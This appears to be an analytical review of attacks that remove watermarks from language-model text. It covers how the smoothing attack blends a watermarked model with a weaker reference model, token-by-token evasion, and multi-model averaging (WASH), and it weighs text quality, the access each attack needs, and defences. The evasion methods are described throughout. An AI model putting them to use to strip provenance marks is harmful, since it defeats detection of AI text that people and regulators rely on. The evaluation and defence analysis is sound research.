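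Chang and colleagues argue that a fixed key is the realistic case because a detector has to know which key the provider used. Their argument is somewhat persuasive when a provider generates many texts. In *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain that existing schemes can preserve the original probabilities in one response but not across many, because the same combination of secret key and context eventually recurs and leads to correlated choices. With Gumbel sampling, a user who asks for a second answer to the same prompt may get the first one again. Wu, Chen and colleagues prove that when keys recur, a watermark with less bias is also weaker, and one with no bias can't be detected. Using a new secret key for every response would avoid the repetition, but the detector would have to try every key, which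 would increase false alarms.

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) reach a different answer in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* by defining quality cryptographically. They call a watermark undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the watermarked model from the original, even after sending it many prompts of the algorithm's choice. Such a watermark can't cause any loss of quality that such an algorithm could measure, because the loss would reveal the watermark. The provider can still detect the watermark with the key.

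Their scheme avoids repeated contexts by starting each response with ordinary random sampling. Once this opening is random enough to be practically unique, the scheme uses it as part of the input to a keyed function that determines the remaining choices. The detector tries each possible opening and checks whether the rest of the text matches the key unusually well. An attacker with unlimited computing time could still find the bias by trying every key, so the guarantee depends on that search being impractical.

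Christ and colleagues agree with the first of the three claims behind smoothing, proving that text with too little randomness can't carry an undetectable watermark. But in their scheme, detection requires longer or less predictable text, with no noticeable fall in quality. The randomness the detector needs grows with the square root of the text's length. Ordinary text accumulates randomness roughly in proportion to its length, so a long enough text will usually have enough.

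Their original scheme is fragile because the detector needs an unbroken stretch of text with enough randomness. Later work has tried to fix this. Golowich and Moitra (2024) aimed for undetectable watermarks that survive when an adversary inserts, deletes or replaces a constant fraction of the tokens. Wang and Shang (2025), in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, present two schemes, a practical one tested on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and a theoretical one with a proof of undetectability. Chang and colleagues did not test any scheme with such a proof.

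An attacker can evade even an undetectable watermark by building the text one token at a time, as Christ and colleagues proved in 2023, before either version of the smoothing attack. The attacker asks the model for one token, adds it to the prompt and asks for the next, as a smoothing attacker also does. Undetectability requires each answer to be almost indistinguishable from the unwatermarked model's, so the finished text is too, and the detector can't identify it. The attacker needs no probabilities or reference model, only a service that lets users specify the beginning of a response. The attack costs more than ordinary generation because the attacker has to send the growing text again at every step. Christ and colleagues calculated that, at GPT-4's 2023 prices, an 8,000-token response would cost $960 instead of $0.48. For 200 tokens, the length in the 2025 experiments, the same calculation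 gives about 61 cents.

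## Whether text quality survived and what follows for robustness

Researchers usually call a watermark robust if an attacker can't evade the detector without making the text worse. The 2025 attack evades most detectors most of the time, so whether the watermarks are robust depends on the quality of the smoothed text. Chang and colleagues conclude that the attack preserves quality and in some respects improves it. Their figures suggest that smoothing lowers quality, but their choice of baseline hides this.

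### Why smoothed text looks fluent but repetitive

OPT-1.3B's unwatermarked text had a perplexity of 11.39 and a diversity of 8.22. The text produced by the attack on KGW had a perplexity of 9.57 and a diversity of 6.72. It was better than OPT-1.3B's unwatermarked text by perplexity but less diverse than the output of either model, since OPT-125M alone scored 7.69 on diversity.

Both changes come largely from one setting. The attack samples only from the ten tokens that each model rates most likely, whereas the baseline texts are sampled from the whole vocabulary. Sampling from the whole vocabulary occasionally picks a very unlikely token, which raises perplexity. In a 200-token text with a perplexity of 10, for example, lowering the probability of ten tokens from 0.1 to 0.001 would raise the perplexity to 12.6. Excluding such tokens lowers perplexity, but it also leaves fewer ways to continue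 the text, so phrases repeat more often.

The experiments that vary K show how strong this effect is. With K = 1, the perplexity of text smoothed against KGW fell to 3.22 and its diversity to 4.54. With K = 15, which Chang and colleagues tried on Unigram, perplexity was 11.73 and diversity 7.11. The apparent gain in fluency was gone, and the smoothed text was worse than unwatermarked text on both measures, though the detector still flagged only 5% of the texts.

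A fairer comparison would limit the target and reference models to ten candidate tokens as well. The paper has no such baseline, but one experiment comes close for the target by using an unwatermarked copy of OPT-1.3B as the reference for the watermarked OPT-1.3B. The two differ mainly where the next token is uncertain, and there the attack relies on the unwatermarked copy, so the output should resemble ordinary OPT-1.3B text with the same ten-token limit. Judged this way, smoothing does degrade the text. Against KGW, the output had a perplexity of 7.0 and a diversity of 7.3 with the unwatermarked copy as reference, compared with 9.6 and 6.7 with OPT-125M, which is worse on both measures.

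How much the attacker still gains over using the reference model alone is harder to determine. With the whole vocabulary available, OPT-125M had a perplexity of 19.57. If the ten-token limit lowered this in the same proportion as it seems to lower OPT-1.3B's, the reference alone would score about 12, and 9.57 would be a real improvement. But another result suggests the gain may be smaller. Raising α from 0.5 to 3 shifts the mixture heavily towards the reference, which should raise perplexity if the reference is much worse. Against KGW, perplexity fell slightly, from 10.03 to 9.45.

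Perplexity also ranks some texts implausibly. Against the Unigram watermark, smoothed text scored 9.4 and GPT-4o's paraphrase of the watermarked text scored 11.2, where lower is better. Few readers would expect a blend of two models with at most 1.3 billion parameters to write better than GPT-4o.

### What a stronger target adds

If smoothing preserves the target's quality, a stronger target should yield better smoothed text. Chang and colleagues tested this by keeping OPT-125M as the reference and increasing the size of the target. The table gives perplexity as scored by OPT-30B.

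| Target | No watermark | Unigram, before attack | Unigram, smoothed | SynthID, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 12.95 | 16.53 | 10.37 | 11.37 |
| OPT-2.7B | 11.75 | 14.31 | 10.35 | 9.84 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.20 | 12.94 | 10.54 | 8.98 |
| OPT-13B | 10.14 | 12.44 | 10.32 | 8.07 |
| OPT-30B | 8.46 | 10.45 | 10.15 | 6.96 |

As the target model grew from 1.3 to 30 billion parameters, the perplexity of its unwatermarked text fell by 4.5 points, but the perplexity of the text from the smoothing attack on Unigram fell by only 0.2. At 30 billion parameters, the smoothed text was worse than the target's unwatermarked text, even with the help of the ten-token limit. It was barely better than the watermarked text, which the attacker could have used without smoothing. Results were much the same for the other watermarks that Chang and colleagues attacked with a reference model, where perplexity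 fell by 0.6 to 1.0 points.

The paper presents this flatness as evidence that the attack scales. It does scale at evading detection, since the detector caught no more than 7% of the smoothed Unigram texts at any target size. For text quality, the flatness suggests that the reference model sets the level. Changing the reference model had a larger effect than changing the target's size. With OPT-1.3B as the target and KGW as the watermark, replacing OPT-125M with OPT-350M as the reference lowered perplexity from 9.6 to 8.5 and raised diversity from 6.7 to 7.0. Using OPT-1.3B as its own reference gave even better figures, but that reference is not weaker than the target.

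With SynthID, by contrast, the smoothed text improved steadily with the target, by 4.4 points in all. The small model plays no part because the attacker redraws tokens from the target's own probabilities. The ten-token limit doesn't seem to explain the low perplexity either, since perplexity for OPT-1.3B stayed at about 10.4 whether K was 1 or 10. Diversity was 8.64, slightly above that of unwatermarked text. These results are the paper's best evidence that quality can survive, but the attack depends on a service that reveals the original probabilities.

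The same procedure did much worse on Gumbel. The smoothed text had a perplexity of 19.25, about the same as OPT-125M's, although its tokens should all have come from OPT-1.3B. In the one pair of texts the paper prints as an example, the watermarked text repeats a paragraph about a data centre almost word for word, while the smoothed text avoids the repetition but includes the garbled phrase "how to set up clinks that back up disks".

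Chang and colleagues measured how close the texts were in meaning to the unwatermarked text, but OPT-125M's own text scored about the same as KGW's smoothed text (54.9 and 55.0 out of 100). They concluded that the measure may not be reliable for this purpose. They did not ask people to rate the texts, nor did they test whether the attacked model could still answer questions.

### What task tests can reveal

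In WASH, a related attack proposed by Wu and colleagues, the attacker averages the next-token probabilities of three to five models from different providers. Each model may carry a watermark, but the providers use different secret keys, so the watermarks' biases tend to cancel. With three models, the average z-score fell below 4 for all six watermarks tested. But even with five models, detectors that examined the finished text still caught 39% of the KGW texts and 43% of those with a Gumbel-type watermark, at a false alarm rate of 5%.

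Simply averaging the models damaged their reasoning, and a test of fluency alone would have missed most of the damage. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, averaging solved 34% of the problems, compared with 51% for the watermarked Llama 3.1 8B on its own. Their scores on a writing benchmark were close, at 3.95 and 4.10. Having another model rewrite the output raised the writing score slightly but cut GSM8K accuracy to about 20%.

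The models' different vocabularies caused the problem. One model may treat "Gracious" as a single token while another splits it in two, so averaging gives each version too little weight. A model also can't continue from a token that isn't in its vocabulary. The full method lets only the models that share the chosen token finish the word, then re-encodes the text for the others. It scored 70% on GSM8K.

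That is higher than unwatermarked Llama's 57%, probably because the mixture included stronger models. Ministral 3 8B, the strongest of the three on this test, scored 84% without a watermark and 82% in the five-model mixture. WASH doesn't replicate smoothing, because all its models have about 8 billion parameters and its theory predicts that the average approaches the models' consensus, not the output of the best one. An attacker who mixes a strong model with a much weaker one has no reason to expect the same result.

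### Smoothing under a shared quality check

*MarkSec*, by Li and colleagues, compares five general removal attacks, including smoothing. Prometheus, a language model designed to grade text, scored the outputs, and an attack succeeded only if it removed the watermark and the output scored at least 3. The table compares smoothing with a plain rewrite by a language model. "Removed" is the share of initially detected texts from which the attack removed the watermark, while "passed" is the share of all outputs that met both conditions.

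| Watermark and target | Smoothing: removed | Smoothing: passed | Rewriting: removed | Rewriting: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW, Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 26% | 67% | 57% |
| KGW, Qwen2.5 7B | 68% | 33% | 88% | 72% |
| Unigram, Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 19% | 75% | 53% |
| Unigram, Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 22% | 98% | 78% |
| SynthID, Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 22% | 89% | 85% |
| SynthID, Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 27% | 97% | 85% |

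The difference is clearest for SynthID. Across the two models, smoothing removed 186 of 191 detected watermarks, but only 49 of those 186 texts passed the quality check. Rewriting removed 178 of 192, and 170 of those 178 texts passed. Rewriting also requires less access because it needs only the finished text. Smoothing is the only one of the five attacks that uses the target model's token scores.

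These figures count against the claim that smoothing preserves quality, but they don't come from an exact replication. Li and colleagues adapted the attack to a system that edits finished watermarked text, whereas the original intervenes while the model is writing. That may also explain why their version removed only 46% of the KGW watermarks from Llama, when Chang and colleagues left 2% of texts detectable on a similar model. Li and colleagues also tested chat models following instructions rather than base models continuing web text, and they used a model rather than people for grading.

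### What access the attack needs

Smoothing requires token probabilities and a service that will continue a response the attacker has begun. Running both models locally, Chang and colleagues took 6.5 seconds to produce a smoothed text from OPT-1.3B, compared with 4.2 seconds for ordinary watermarked text. An attacker using a remote service would have to send a separate request for each token.

For green-list watermarks, the reference model must also share the target's vocabulary. In the 2025 experiments, both models in each pair came from the same family. Li and colleagues had no matching small model for Mistral, so they left out smoothing for KGW, Unigram and one other watermark on that model. For a closed commercial model, a matching open model may not exist. The attacker would then have to reconcile two vocabularies, the problem that halved accuracy in the plain version of WASH.

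A real service is exposed to the attack only if it watermarks its text and returns token probabilities. According to Chang and colleagues, OpenAI's API returned the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens in 2025, more than the attack needs. Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026) notes that OpenAI uses SynthID for images, but the attack matters only for watermarked text. Gemini's text is watermarked. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that text from Claude models launched in the EU after 2 August 2026 is also watermarked, wherever in the world Claude is offered. Anthropic says that several other major providers are starting to watermark text too. As more of them do, the probabilities each service returns will matter more.

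### Possible defences

The simplest defence is to withhold the probabilities. Chang and colleagues accept that this would hinder the attack, but a provider would have to hide even the top token's probability. When the attack used only that probability (K = 1), the detector caught just 9% of the smoothed KGW texts, although the texts were very repetitive. They object that restrictions are hard to enforce and would hurt legitimate users, who rely on probabilities to find errors, audit bias and see when a model is unsure.

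The harm to users is a serious objection to withholding probabilities, but the objection about enforcement is weaker, since a provider controls what its own service returns. An attacker could still estimate the probabilities by requesting the same next token many times. With a hundred requests per token, the attacker could estimate a 50% probability to within about ten percentage points, but a 200-token text would then take 20,000 requests. Withholding probabilities therefore makes smoothing much harder but still possible, and it doesn't prevent paraphrasing.

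Providers could also coordinate their watermarks. In a control experiment, Wu and colleagues copied the changes that one model's watermark made to shared tokens onto the other two models at every step. Averaging the three models then no longer removed the signal. The z-score stayed above 4 for every watermark and reached 25 for the strongest. In practice, competing companies would have to agree on a common signal and presumably share secret information about it. Coordination would also not stop the attack by Chang and colleagues, which uses a reference model with no watermark. People can already download and run many such models, and an agreement between providers would not add a watermark to those copies.

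Other schemes attach the watermark to the meaning of whole sentences instead of to tokens. In k-SwordStamp, which Diaa and colleagues propose, an encoder turns short units of text into points in a space of meanings, and a secret key marks some regions of that space as valid. The provider generates 64 candidates for each unit and keeps the one deepest inside a valid region. A rewrite that keeps the meaning should usually stay in the same region. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the strongest attack that used only the text succeeded on 10.8% of documents, compared with 33.3% for the scheme k-SwordStamp builds on. An attacker with the detector and its secret key succeeded on 39.7%.

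The added robustness lowered the judged quality of the watermarked text from 80.6% to 76.2% and required the provider to draw about 107 candidates per sentence instead of five. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the level used in the smoothing experiments, the success rate of the strongest text-only attack rose to 20.6%. The tests covered only English news passages of up to 256 tokens.

Diaa and colleagues did not test smoothing, but its success would probably depend on access to the model's token probabilities here too. The watermark comes from choosing between finished candidates, so those probabilities don't contain it. If the service returned them, an attacker could sample tokens from them directly and get unwatermarked text, as with SynthID. A sentence-level watermark therefore defends against rewriting, but the provider would still have to restrict access to the probabilities.

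### Can an attacker remove any watermark?

Chang and colleagues say their results reveal fundamental limitations in current watermarks. In a 2024 theorem, Zhang and colleagues go further, arguing that repeated small edits can remove any watermark. The attacker makes random changes to the text and rejects any that lower its quality. After enough changes, the result depends so little on the original that the detector flags it no more often than ordinary text. The proof, which *Sandcastles in the Storm* restates, assumes that the edits soon erase all traces of the starting text and that the attacker can judge quality reliably.

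*Sandcastles in the Storm* found that neither assumption held well. Every edited text still showed traces of its origin after hundreds of changes, and the best automatic judges of quality were right only 77% of the time. These failures explain why attacks succeeded only 26% of the time before human review and 10% after. The results are good evidence against the claim that anyone can remove any watermark in practice.

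The results on the editing attack don't refute smoothing, because slow erasure is a problem only for attackers who start from a watermarked text, and smoothing doesn't require one. But if human review of text quality cut the editing attack's success by more than half, the automatic measures in the 2025 experiments may overstate smoothing's success too.

### The European requirement

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect in August 2026 and, as the Free Press Journal reports, requires providers to mark AI output where technically feasible. The Act as adopted in 2024 also requires the marking to be robust as far as technically feasible, taking into account its cost and the state of the art. It doesn't specify which attacks a watermark must withstand, so a successful laboratory attack does not by itself show that a provider has broken the rule.
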